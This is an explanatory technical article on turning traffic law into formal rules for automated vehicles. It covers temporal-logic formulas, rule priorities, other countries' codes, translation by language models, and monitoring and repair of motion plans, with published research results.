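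- If the ego vehicle is closer than the safe distance, it may brake as hard as it likes.

The threshold for unnecessary braking is 2 m/s², at which a car needs 15 seconds to stop from 108 km/h. The same researchers assume that the ego vehicle can brake five times as hard, and their traffic-light rule expects drivers to brake at up to 4 m/s² for a yellow light. The 2 and 4 m/s² values are both defensible, but neither is in the statute. About 5 per cent of the highD vehicles braked "unnecessarily" by the 2 m/s² definition, and a higher threshold could only have reduced that share.

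The formula also allows only one reason for braking, a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The ordinary-language version of the rule uses the word "obstacle", but the predicate checks only for vehicles. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² on an otherwise empty road to avoid a lost tyre therefore violates R-G2, though a court is unlikely to call this braking without reason.

Thresholds can also come from data. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor by Yu and others, who analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car typically has to deviate sideways before it interferes with others. Using such data brings a formula closer to what people regard as reasonable. But it would be a bad way to set the safe distance, because if more than a third of drivers follow too closely, a threshold based on their behaviour would permit it.

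### Open terms, exceptions and conflicts

Traffic law is more precise than most law because road users have to coordinate within seconds. It still contains open terms, exceptions and rules that contradict each other, and numerical values cannot resolve all of these difficulties. Dutch traffic law has examples of all three.

Some traffic rules use terms that depend on judgement. Drivers must keep to the right "as much as possible", may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. Other terms are clear to people but hard for a machine to apply. For example, road users may not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, so an automated car has to recognise one.

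The regulations settle many conflicts between rules themselves. Instructions from police officers and other authorised officials override signs and rules, signs override general rules, and temporary signs override permanent ones. If two speed limits apply, the lower one takes precedence. Where the regulations don't settle a conflict, a specific rule usually overrides a general one, and a statute overrides a lower regulation. Even so, the rule that drivers who are changing lanes or reversing must give way to all other traffic can contradict the ordinary priority rules, and the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 that this rule comes first.

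The hardest provision to formalize is article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it can override a specific rule if obeying that rule would cause danger. A programmer can add known exceptions to a formula, as with the cut-in exception in R-G1, but cannot anticipate every situation in which article 5 might apply.

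California has a similar rule against driving so slowly that it blocks traffic. Police there stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety reasons. The car would not have violated the German formula R-G4, which allows speeds up to 54 km/h (about 34 mph) below what is possible.

Obeying every traffic rule does not always protect a driver from liability. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuring a cyclist or pedestrian unless the accident was due to force majeure, which courts rarely accept. Drivers must allow for cyclists who ride without lights or fail to give way. A car programmed on the assumption that everyone else obeys the law could therefore comply with every formalized rule and still leave its owner liable.

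There are two ways to program conflicting rules. One is to keep the rules as they stand in the traffic code and add an order of priority for when they conflict. This stays closer to the legal text and is easier to update. The other is to write every exception into the rule itself. A monitor then has a single formula to check, but changing one rule may require changing several others. Some formal version of the law is useful even when a car learns to drive from examples, because the developers need something to test its behaviour against.

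### Letting an ambulance through

The second approach is the one that Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, applied in 2023 to a car waiting at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. Without the exception, their formula requires the car to stand in front of the stop line. The extended formula reads:

G ( at intersection ∧ red light ⟹ ( stop line in front ∧ standing still ) ∨ ( priority vehicle behind ∧ crossing the stop line ) )

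The "or" (∨) allows the car to cross but does not require it to, because a car that stays where it is still satisfies the first half. Manas and Paschke nevertheless classify staying put as a violation, since the car must give way to the ambulance. To express this, the formula would have to require crossing whenever an emergency vehicle needs the lane and crossing is safe. It would also need a condition for the blue light or siren, which they leave out for brevity.

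They tested this exception and one other, that a car must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even if the car's light is green. Recorded datasets rarely contain such situations, so they took scenarios from CommonRoad and changed the vehicles' positions by hand to make one compliant and one non-compliant version of each. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which is too slow for a car that replans several times a second. They suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

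### Rulebooks

Writing exceptions one by one works only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking the rules instead, so that a car that cannot obey all of them breaks the least important. Censi and colleagues developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car supplier Aptiv.

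In a rulebook, every rule is a function that assigns a number to each possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. A speed rule might measure how long the car exceeded the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy it transferred to human bodies. The MTL formulas in CommonRoad are only true or false, so they treat a car that is 1 km/h too fast the same as one that is 50 km/h too fast.

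Under this ranking, course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the rulebook ranks all rules from top to bottom, the planner compares the courses on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only to break a tie.

Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car has four options:

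| Option | Stuck behind the vehicle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes or stops too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: cross the boundary and pass | no | yes | no |
| d: the same with a longer detour | no | yes | no |

Getting past the blockage ranks highest and a short path lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above staying in the lane, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary even if it is a solid line. If the rulebook ranks neither rule above the other, b and c are not comparable, and the manufacturer may choose either. Censi and colleagues tested both complete rankings on the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe. The car passed the vehicle within the lane under one ranking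 and across the boundary under the other.

Under a strict ranking, a lower rule can never outweigh a higher one, so a planner that puts clearance first will cross the line even to gain a few centimetres of space whenever the gap is below the required minimum. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on where the engineers set that minimum. Rulebooks also allow rules of equal rank, which engineers can combine into a weighted sum.

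The order of the rules can also be a moral choice. In another experiment, the planner received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving against the traffic at a higher expected speed. Censi and colleagues argue that society, not engineers, should decide such priorities in a public debate.

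A rulebook's ranking determines which rule a car breaks, but it doesn't make the violation lawful. A human driver who swerves across a solid line to avoid a crash can plead necessity, and the court decides whether the danger justified it. A manufacturer could use its rulebook to explain why the car broke a rule, but the court may disagree with the ranking.

### What the German rules leave out

The CommonRoad rules contain no such ranking. A car passes the combined motorway check only if it satisfies every rule, which gives odd results in an emergency. A driver who breaks down and stops on the hard shoulder violates R-I1, the rule against stopping. So does a driver whom the police wave over.

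The 2022 intersection rules do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, police hand signals, buses, rail vehicles or crossings. They also leave out congestion, waiting inside an intersection, and how a car should behave as it approaches one. Maierhofer and colleagues listed pedestrians, cyclists and further urban rules as future work. Manas and Paschke have since covered one small part of this with a rule for a pedestrian at a green light, which is outside the CommonRoad rule set.

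Manas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most research handled only a subset of the rules, and that encoding the full traffic code of even one country and keeping it up to date was still daunting. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

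## Which other traffic codes have been formalized, and can software do the translating?

Researchers have formalized parts of several other traffic codes, usually a few rules at a time. They choose a logic based on whether they want to prove something about the rules, test driving software or monitor a car on the road.

### From the Vienna Convention to the UK Highway Code

Rizaldi's group and later Linker encoded parts of the Vienna Convention in Isabelle/HOL to prove safety properties by machine, according to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026). Other projects use the convention to supplement national law. Manas and Paschke, for example, drew on both article 34 of the convention and the StVO for the emergency-vehicle exception they added to the German red-light rule.

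In 2020, Karimi and Duggirala formalized US rules for uncontrolled intersections, where no light or sign settles who goes first. They used first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations but has no operators for time. According to Manas and Paschke, Karimi and Duggirala added time as a parameter and ran the rules in Clingo, a solver that works out which conclusions follow from given rules and facts. Manas and Paschke object that first-order logic becomes undecidable with three variables, so no algorithm can settle every such formula. This matters for proofs about all possible scenes, but evaluating the rules in one scene with a limited number of cars and time steps always finishes.

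Other researchers wrote the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. Temporal logic has no operator for permission.

The UK Highway Code has 14 rules for road junctions, numbered 170 to 183. Alves and others first wrote three of them in LTL, where a "safe gap" is just a symbol that is true or false. In 2021, Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, turned to a logic that describes how the road is divided up at a given moment. A car has a reservation, the space it occupies, and may have a claim, the space it plans to move into. The "chop" operator (⌢) puts one stretch of road in front of another. The condition that car A has a safe gap at a junction then reads:

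⟨ (re(A) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(A) ∧ cs) ⟩

Here re(A) is the car's reservation, cs means that the stretch lies on the junction, and sg(A) is a free stretch at least as long as the car needs. The road ahead of the car must be free up to the junction, and the junction must have a large enough gap. The researchers give no figure for the length the car needs, which depends on the surface, the weather and the brakes. Their road model has no pavements, so a pedestrian who is crossing, or about to cross, blocks the full width of the road.

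*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) uses such conditions in timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. For rule 170, the car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction", and then checks for a gap if no collision threatens and no pedestrian is ahead. It enters only if it finds a gap, and otherwise starts checking again. Alves and Schwammberger had not yet tested the automata when they published this research preview.

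### Chinese law in a simulator and on the road

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote Chinese traffic law in a language based on STL to test driving software for violations. The language's variables describe the scene from the driver's seat, such as "stop line ahead within two metres". The team could express 57 of the 60 relevant rules, but not, for example, the one requiring drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24 rules, partly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks.

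Their program first works out the ways to violate a formula. If c must hold whenever a or b holds, a car violates the rule when a holds without c or when b holds without c. The program then varies the positions and speeds of other road users, the weather and the time of day, and builds on the scenarios that come closest to a violation.

Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, violated 14 of the 24 rules in testing. It also had an accident in 173 of the test cases. In one test, the light turned yellow after the car had reached the stop line, and the car hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but rushed the yellow light and caused an accident. Apollo received the true positions of obstacles from the simulator, so errors in detecting them cannot explain these results.

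The monitor mentioned earlier, which uses thresholds taken from driving data, comes from Yu's group at Tsinghua University and runs inside the car. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that 25 of the 49 articles in the traffic chapter of the Chinese regulations concern how a motor vehicle drives, and split them into 93 smaller provisions. They tested the monitor on six articles, using 53,761 recorded vehicle tracks from motorways and 30,953 from intersections. It checks an article only when the situation that article covers arises, and it took about 1.3 milliseconds per evaluation on a computer in a commercial vehicle.

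Where an article was vague, Yu and colleagues chose thresholds so that permitted behaviour would not lead to a crash or make other drivers brake or steer noticeably. For the ban on driving on the lane marking, for instance, they measured how long drivers take to change lanes, which was at most six seconds in 99.04 per cent of cases. Because the monitor is meant for law enforcement, they would rather miss a violation than accuse a lawful driver, so finding no violation is weaker evidence that a driver obeyed the law than a reported violation is that the driver broke it.

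### What carries over to another country

Yu and colleagues argue that traffic codes restrict much the same behaviour and differ mainly in their thresholds. Following distance is an example. Article 80 of the Chinese regulations requires at least 50 metres on a motorway at speeds below 100 km/h. With both cars at 90 km/h, the German formula R-G1 requires about 9 metres, so a 30-metre gap complies in Germany but not in China. An engineer would only have to replace the safe-distance calculation. The lanelets and the predicates "in the same lane" and "in front of" stay the same, because they describe the geometry of the road.

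Sun and colleagues' language also has a setting for which side the driver sits on, and they used the language for Singapore's traffic laws as well. Sign numbers such as 205 and 720 are German and need to be replaced for other countries.

Priority is different, because the rule itself can be reversed. Suppose one car turns left at an intersection without lights or signs, and an oncoming car turns right into the same road. The German rule R-IN5 requires the car turning left to wait, while article 52 of the Chinese regulations requires the car turning right to wait. The predicates, including "turning left", "oncoming" and the conflict area, mean the same in both countries, but the formulas built from them give priority to different cars. If an automated car turned left in China by the German formula, it and the oncoming car would wait for each other. If it turned left in Germany by the Chinese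 rule, it would pull out in front of a driver with priority.

This difference is not visible in the language of Sun and colleagues. Their formula for article 52 requires the car to wait until no vehicle with priority is ahead, which would be correct in both countries. The national rule is in the program code that decides which vehicles have priority, so a lawyer who read only the formula could not check that rule.

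### Checking the rules themselves

Two formal rules contradict each other if, in some situation, no behaviour can satisfy both. Alves and Schwammberger give the example of a rule that cars must stop at a red light and another that lets them turn on red if there is a green arrow. They plan to run the automata for several rules in parallel in the model checker UPPAAL, which searches the possible sequences of states for conflicts. They expect the situation to determine which rule takes precedence.

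Checking that a formula matches the law is harder. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* combines model checking with equivalence verification, which in general establishes whether two formulations always give the same result. Both techniques need a reference to compare the formula with, such as a second version of the rule or a list of properties the formula should have, and a person has to get that reference right too.

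A formula can be wrong without contradicting any other rule. Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. In the LTL version that Schwammberger and Alves quote from the earlier work, the car must stop until there is a safe gap that lasts until it enters. In standard LTL, "A until B" is already true if B is true at the start. If the junction is empty when the car arrives, a safe gap already exists, so the car can cross the line without stopping. The formula conflicts with no other rule, so a search for contradictions would not find this mistake.

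### Letting a language model translate

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models to translate the rules. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave the model the list of MTL operators, the permitted predicates and two worked examples. Each example splits a rule into parts, translates them one by one, and combines the results. A parser then checks the grammar of the output. To reduce random variation, they ran the model five times on each rule and took the majority answer.

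Zin and colleagues translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. A 2025 system by some of the same researchers relied on people to clarify each rule first. The new system uses a single prompt with four stages. The model identifies who must or may do what and under which conditions, describes the scene, including unstated facts, writes the rule, and presents it with an explanation.

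Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a model to label each with the road features it applies to, from a catalogue of 227. For a given scene, the program retrieves the provisions whose labels all fit, and the model turns them into lists of what the car must and must not do, written in ordinary language rather than formulas.

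| System | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manas and colleagues (TR2MTL), with GPT-4 | 50 rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention | 72.91% correct; 43.75% without the step-by-step examples |
| Zin and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line | 75% correct; 60% and 55% with two simpler methods |
| Jian and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B | 896 combinations of road features | Word-overlap score of 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions (maximum 1) |

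The test sets are small. Zin and colleagues' method got 15 rules right, only three more than the better of the simpler methods. Jian and colleagues' score measures shared words, so a requirement could lose a decisive word such as "left" and still score well. All three studies used models that were older or smaller than the strongest available in 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes.

### Typical errors

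With GPT-4, the TR2MTL prompt produced no grammatical errors. Most mistakes were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. Some wrong predicates are easy to notice because no program code exists for them, as when the model writes "stop in front (ego)" instead of "in front (ego, stop)".

A wrong connective is more dangerous because the formula still runs. One test rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads" and requires drivers to give way to certain pedestrians and cyclists. Only the two GPT models correctly interpreted this as a roundabout *or* a crossroads. With "and", the rule applies only to a car that is at both at once, which never happens, so the formula counts every drive as compliant, even one in which the car hits a pedestrian.

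Zin and colleagues found other errors:

- One rule forbids starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the solid line. No method captured the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition.
- The model wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without saying what distance is safe.
- Prolog has no temporal operators, so a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition without any "until".

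Jian and colleagues report that untrained models attach too many road features to a provision. If a provision mentions traffic lights, for example, they also label it "crosswalk". The program retrieves a provision only if all its labels fit the scene, so the extra label would make it miss the provision at a light without a crosswalk.

### Who checks the translation?

A parser can confirm that a formula obeys the grammar of its logic, but not that it matches the law. People have to check that, and they also make mistakes. The StVO requires drivers to keep to a speed that allows constant control. To make this precise, Manas and colleagues replaced it with terms such as staying below the speed limit, so a driver doing 95 km/h on ice where the limit is 100 would comply. Their model answer for the roundabout rule also exempts a car at sign 205, the German give-way sign. If the sign applies to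 that car, the formula removes the duty to give way where the sign imposes it.

Sun and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows drivers to turn right on red if they do not hinder anyone, but their formula requires a car turning right to be moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is ahead. A cautious driver who waits for green obeys the law but violates the formula, so some behaviour that their tool reports as a violation may be lawful.

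For now, people still do the final check. Manas and colleagues designed TR2MTL to help experts, who can pick or edit a formula rather than write one from scratch. Zin and colleagues describe their method as free of human intervention, but experts still had to judge every translation, and they rejected five of the 20. Jian and colleagues also used their derived requirements to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. The monitor detected illegal crossing or straddling of lane markings by 85 per cent of the systems. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but the 15 test scenarios cover only a small part of the law.

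In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe an alternative in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English and an ordinary program compiles it into MTL. The program always translates the same sentence the same way, but the experts would still have to rewrite the whole traffic code in that form.

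## How does a program check a plan against a formula and repair it?

To check a plan against a formula, a monitor evaluates each predicate on the vehicles' states at fixed time steps, for instance every 0.1 seconds. It then works outwards through the formula, applying one operator at a time to the results. The table shows this for the stop-sign rule, with one-second steps and an intersection without a traffic light.

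| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop line in front | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Standing still | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Both true for the last 3 s | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| This happened at least once | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Passing the line | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Rule holds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

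The car stands still for only two seconds, from 1 s to 3 s, so it has not made a full stop when it passes the line at 5 s. The last row therefore contains a "no", and the outermost "globally" makes the whole formula false. If the car had stood until 4 s, the third row would have a "yes" at 4 s and the rule would hold.

Operators such as "once" refer to the past, so the monitor also needs a record of what the car did before the plan begins. For example, when the car drives off, its three-second wait is no longer part of any plan.

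### Measuring the margin

If the formula is in signal temporal logic (STL), the monitor can also compute the plan's robustness, the margin by which the plan satisfies or violates the formula. Suppose the speed limit is 30 m/s and a plan has speeds of 28, 29 and 31 m/s at its three time steps. The margins to the limit are 2, 1 and −1 m/s. The "globally" operator takes the smallest of these, so the robustness is −1 m/s. The minus sign means that the plan violates the rule, and the size means that it exceeds the limit by at most 1 m/s.

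The other operators work in a similar way:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | the value of A with the opposite sign |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| globally A | the smallest value of A over the time interval |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the time interval |
| A until B | for each moment, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

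If the speeds are 28, 29 and 29 m/s, the robustness is 1. The car can then drive up to 1 m/s faster than planned without breaking the rule. Some researchers use robustness as a training signal for learned planners.

Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a plan that exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s for a single step has the same robustness as one that does so for ten seconds. It also mixes units. If a rule requires a car to obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance, the monitor has to take the smaller of, say, 1 m/s and 5 metres, which is meaningless unless someone first puts both on a common scale.

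### When the plan ends before the rule does

A rule that begins with "globally" applies to the whole drive, but a plan covers only a few seconds. Checking a plan can therefore show that the car will break the rule if it follows the plan, but not that it will always obey the rule. For a rule that begins with "eventually", the check can show that the required event will happen if the car follows the plan, but not that it will never happen.

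Two conventions handle the missing part. Weak semantics counts a requirement as satisfied unless the plan itself violates it, and strong semantics counts it as satisfied only if the plan establishes that it is met.

| Requirement | Planned speeds (m/s) | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always below 30 | 28, 29, 29 | satisfied | not satisfied |
| Always below 30 | 28, 29, 31 | not satisfied | not satisfied |
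| Eventually at a standstill | 20, 15, 10 | satisfied | not satisfied |
| Eventually at a standstill | 10, 5, 0 | satisfied | satisfied |

Neither convention works for every rule. No plan can satisfy "always" under strong semantics, and every plan satisfies "eventually" under weak semantics. Lin and colleagues describe weak semantics as the common choice for "always". *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) uses a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences, in which anything that must happen "next" or "eventually" has to happen before the sequence ends.

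The weak reading of "globally" can accept a plan that leads to a violation. Suppose a plan ends with the car 5 metres before a stop line and moving at 15 m/s. The car has not crossed the line, so the plan passes. But even braking at 10 m/s², the car needs more than 11 metres to stop, so every possible next plan breaks the rule.

Recordings have a similar problem at their beginning. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) presents STL formulas that find dangerous situations, such as a risky cut-in, in recorded drives. In early trials, most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, for example when the two vehicles were already in danger at the start. The researchers solved this by requiring a safe period at the beginning of each scenario.

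### Looking past the current state

Predictive monitoring also accounts for what the car can still do. If two cars are both 2 metres from a stop line, one moving at 1 m/s and the other at 10 m/s, they have the same distance margin, but only the slower one can still stop in time.

Lin and colleagues capture this difference with a measure called model predictive robustness. For a given traffic situation, they sample 1,500 possible future states of the ego vehicle over the next 1.56 seconds, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If a predicate is true now, its robustness is the share of samples in which it is also true. If it is false now, its robustness is minus the share in which it is false. Before a final scaling step, a predicate that is true now and in 1,200 of the samples therefore gets 0.8, and one that is false now and in 1,200 of the samples gets −0.8. All predicates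 are on the same scale, whether they concern speeds or distances.

Lin and colleagues do the sampling in advance, on recorded German traffic, and then train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value from similar examples, for each predicate. In the car, this model estimates the robustness from measurements such as the speed and the distance to the stop line. The estimate cannot prove anything about a plan, so Lin and colleagues use it only to rank possible repairs, and a conventional monitor still decides whether a plan satisfies the formula.

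### Removing rule-breaking states before planning

A monitor does not suggest a better plan. Irani Liu and Althoff (2023) point out in *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* that a planner may have to produce and check many trajectories before one passes a complex set of rules. They instead first remove the states that break a rule, then let the planner search only the remaining states.

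The program computes the reachable set, which in this example is the range of speeds the car can have after each second. Suppose the car is driving at 28 m/s where the limit is 30 m/s, and in one second it can speed up by 3 m/s or slow down by 8 m/s. After one second, it can have any speed from 20 to 31 m/s. The program removes the speeds above the limit and continues from the range of 20 to 30 m/s. After two seconds, the car can have any speed from 12 to 33 m/s, and the program again removes those above 30 m/s. The planned speed of 31 m/s from the earlier example is no longer in the set, so the planner never considers it.

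The speed limit is easy because each moment can be checked by itself. For a rule about the past, such as the stop-sign rule, the program must also keep track of what the car has done. Lercher and Althoff convert the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions that the program steps through as time advances. An automaton for the stop-sign rule needs states such as "has not stopped yet", "has been standing for one step" and "has completed the stop". A position beyond the line is allowed only in the last of these. At each time step, their program does three things:

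1. It computes every position and speed that the car can reach from the previous sets, using a simple model of the car as a moving point with limited acceleration.
2. It removes the positions and speeds for which the automaton has no permitted transition, because they break the rule.
3. It merges the remaining pieces if they belong to the same automaton state, so that their number stays manageable.

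The 2023 method of Irani Liu and Althoff splits the set by every predicate at every step and checks the rules only at the end. Lercher and Althoff's program takes considerably less time because it discards illegal states early and ignores predicates that no longer matter. For example, if a rule requires something to happen eventually, the program ignores the predicates in that requirement once it has happened.

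The result is one or more driving corridors, each a sequence of limits on position and speed, with one set for each time step. Behind a slow lorry, one corridor may lead along the right-hand lane at a safe distance, and another may lead past the lorry in the left-hand lane. The planner chooses a corridor and looks for a comfortable trajectory inside it. Planners often need only one corridor, so Lercher and Althoff's method in *Efficient Driving Corridor Extraction for Autonomous Vehicles Using Best-First Reachability Analysis* searches the most promising options first and can stop before computing the whole reachable set.

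The same technique can narrow down where other cars may go. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies it to a road with a no-passing sign and removes the areas that another car could reach only by ignoring the sign or leaving the road.

No efficient program can compute the exact set, so these methods compute an over-approximation, which contains every compliant trajectory and usually some others. If the set is empty at some time step, no compliant trajectory exists under the model's assumptions. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses this to reject driving actions that a language model proposes. A non-empty set does not prove that a compliant trajectory exists, because everything left in it may come from the approximation, so Lercher and Althoff still require the planner to ensure that the finished trajectory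 obeys the rules.

### Repairing a plan

If a plan breaks a rule, the planner can start from scratch. Lin and colleagues argue that this wastes computing time and can make the car's behaviour inconsistent, which may confuse other drivers. Their program keeps the first part of the plan and replaces the rest. Like TUM's safety layer, it runs between the planner and the controller and works with any planner.

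To repair a plan, the program needs to know two times. The time-to-violation is the first time step at which the plan breaks the rule. In the speed example, where the car drives at 28, 29 and 31 m/s at steps 0, 1 and 2, it is step 2. The time-to-comply is the last step at which the car can still leave the plan and obey the rule. In the example it is step 1, because the car is driving at 29 m/s and can accelerate less than planned, whereas at step 2 it is already driving at 31 m/s. A repaired plan might have speeds of 28, 29 and 29.5 m/s, with a robustness of 0.5.

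Speed is a simple case because a car can stop accelerating almost immediately. Before a stop line, the gap between the two times is larger because the car needs room to brake.

Complex rules often offer several ways to comply. Before the drive, Lin and colleagues rewrite each formula as a combination of simpler statements. They turn the stop-sign rule into five, of which at least one must be true throughout the plan:

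- One step earlier, the line was not in front of the car.
- The line is in front of the car.
- There is no stop sign.
- A working traffic light controls the intersection.
- The car has already stood at the line for three seconds.

A plan that runs the stop sign makes all five false, and the program has to choose which to make true. It uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines two solvers. One is a SAT solver, which finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The other checks whether a car could actually drive in a way that produces those values. In each planning cycle, the repair proceeds as follows:

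1. The monitor finds the time-to-violation.
2. The SAT solver proposes which statements to change. It starts with those whose robustness is closest to zero, because these should be the easiest to change.
3. The program looks for the time-to-comply. The exact value would require checking infinitely many manoeuvres, so it tries a few standard ones, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering, and takes the latest moment at which one of them still works.
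4. From that moment on, it computes the reachable sets that satisfy the proposal and avoid collisions. If a set is empty, it rules out the proposal and returns to step 2.
5. It picks a corridor and computes a trajectory inside it that avoids harsh acceleration.
6. The monitor checks the repaired plan against the rule, and the program returns the plan only if it passes.

In one recorded scene with a stop line, the first statement had a robustness of −0.001 and the other four were between −0.968 and −1, so the solver tried the first one. That attempt failed because the statement concerns the past, which no manoeuvre can change. The second attempt required the line to stay in front of the car, and the program found that the car could comply by braking.

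The rewriting makes the rules slightly stricter. For example, a plan that covers the end of the three-second wait and the moment when the car drives off obeys the original formula, but none of the five statements is true throughout the plan. Lin and colleagues expect such changes to be uncommon within a plan of a few seconds, and they partly relax the stricter version when they compute the reachable sets.

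Waiting until the last moment can also leave the repaired plan little room to brake gently, because the time-to-comply may be the last point at which full braking works. Lin and colleagues suggest assuming weaker braking when calculating the time-to-comply, which would start the repair earlier.

### Results on recorded traffic

Lin and colleagues tested the repair on 150 randomly selected scenes from the German drone datasets highD and inD, each lasting up to four seconds. In every scene, a human driver had broken a rule, and the program treated this driver's path as the faulty plan. The table shows three examples.

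| Scene | First violation | Latest workable point | Repair took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: too close and too fast | 2.6 s | 2.4 s | 127 ms |
| Stop line | 3.0 s | 2.4 s | 88 ms |
| Car with priority at an intersection | 1.8 s | 1.0 s | 193 ms |

Over all 150 scenes, a repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96 per cent of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds. The program spent almost all of this time computing the time-to-comply, the reachable sets and the final trajectory. The SAT solver took about 30 microseconds. The program was written in Python and ran on a single thread of a server processor, so a faster implementation is possible. However, a car's computer also has other work to do.

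The researchers compared the repair with two ways of planning a new trajectory. The first, mixed-integer programming, writes the rules as constraints with yes-or-no variables and passes them to an optimizer. The second, sampling, generates many candidate trajectories and picks the best-scoring one that obeys the rules.

| Share of scenes solved | Motorway rules | Stop line | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
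| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| New plan by mixed-integer programming | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| New plan by sampling | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

On the motorway, all three methods solved almost every scene, so the repair's advantage is speed. In the motorway example, the other two methods took 1.7 and 1.4 seconds. At intersections, the repair also solved many more scenes. The mixed-integer method often failed there because it can only handle simple shapes, so it replaced the conflict area with a larger box that left no room for a lawful trajectory.

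The comparison probably gives repair an advantage. Lin and colleagues added a rule check to an existing sampling planner without changing its other settings, including a cost function that ranks hard braking very low. In the priority example, the planner's first 270 samples contained no solution, and the researchers had to increase the number to 5,508. A planner designed for these rules might do better.

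They also removed parts of their method to see what each contributes. Without reachable sets, a random search took around half a second for the motorway and stop-line rules and exceeded its one-second limit in the priority scenes. Replacing model predictive robustness with an older measure slowed the safe-distance repair from 127 to 157 milliseconds on average, but this difference is modest given how much the times varied.

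Branching off at the latest workable point made the repair faster and the ride smoother for the motorway and stop-line rules. For the priority rule, repairing the plan from its beginning was faster, taking 117 milliseconds instead of 181. Lin and colleagues leave open how best to choose the branching point.

### In a simulator and on the road

In recorded scenes, the other vehicles cannot react to a repaired plan. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran their program in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the repaired plans controlled the car. The main planner came from *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023). It also uses reachable sets but covers only a few rules, such as speed limits and traffic lights. It repeatedly produced plans that broke the stop-sign rule, and the program repaired them, so the car waited at the line for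 three seconds. In a second run, the car let an oncoming vehicle pass before turning left.

These demonstrations cover two rules and don't measure how often the repair succeeds in continuous driving. The monitor's verdicts also depended on the simple prediction that other vehicles would keep their current acceleration.

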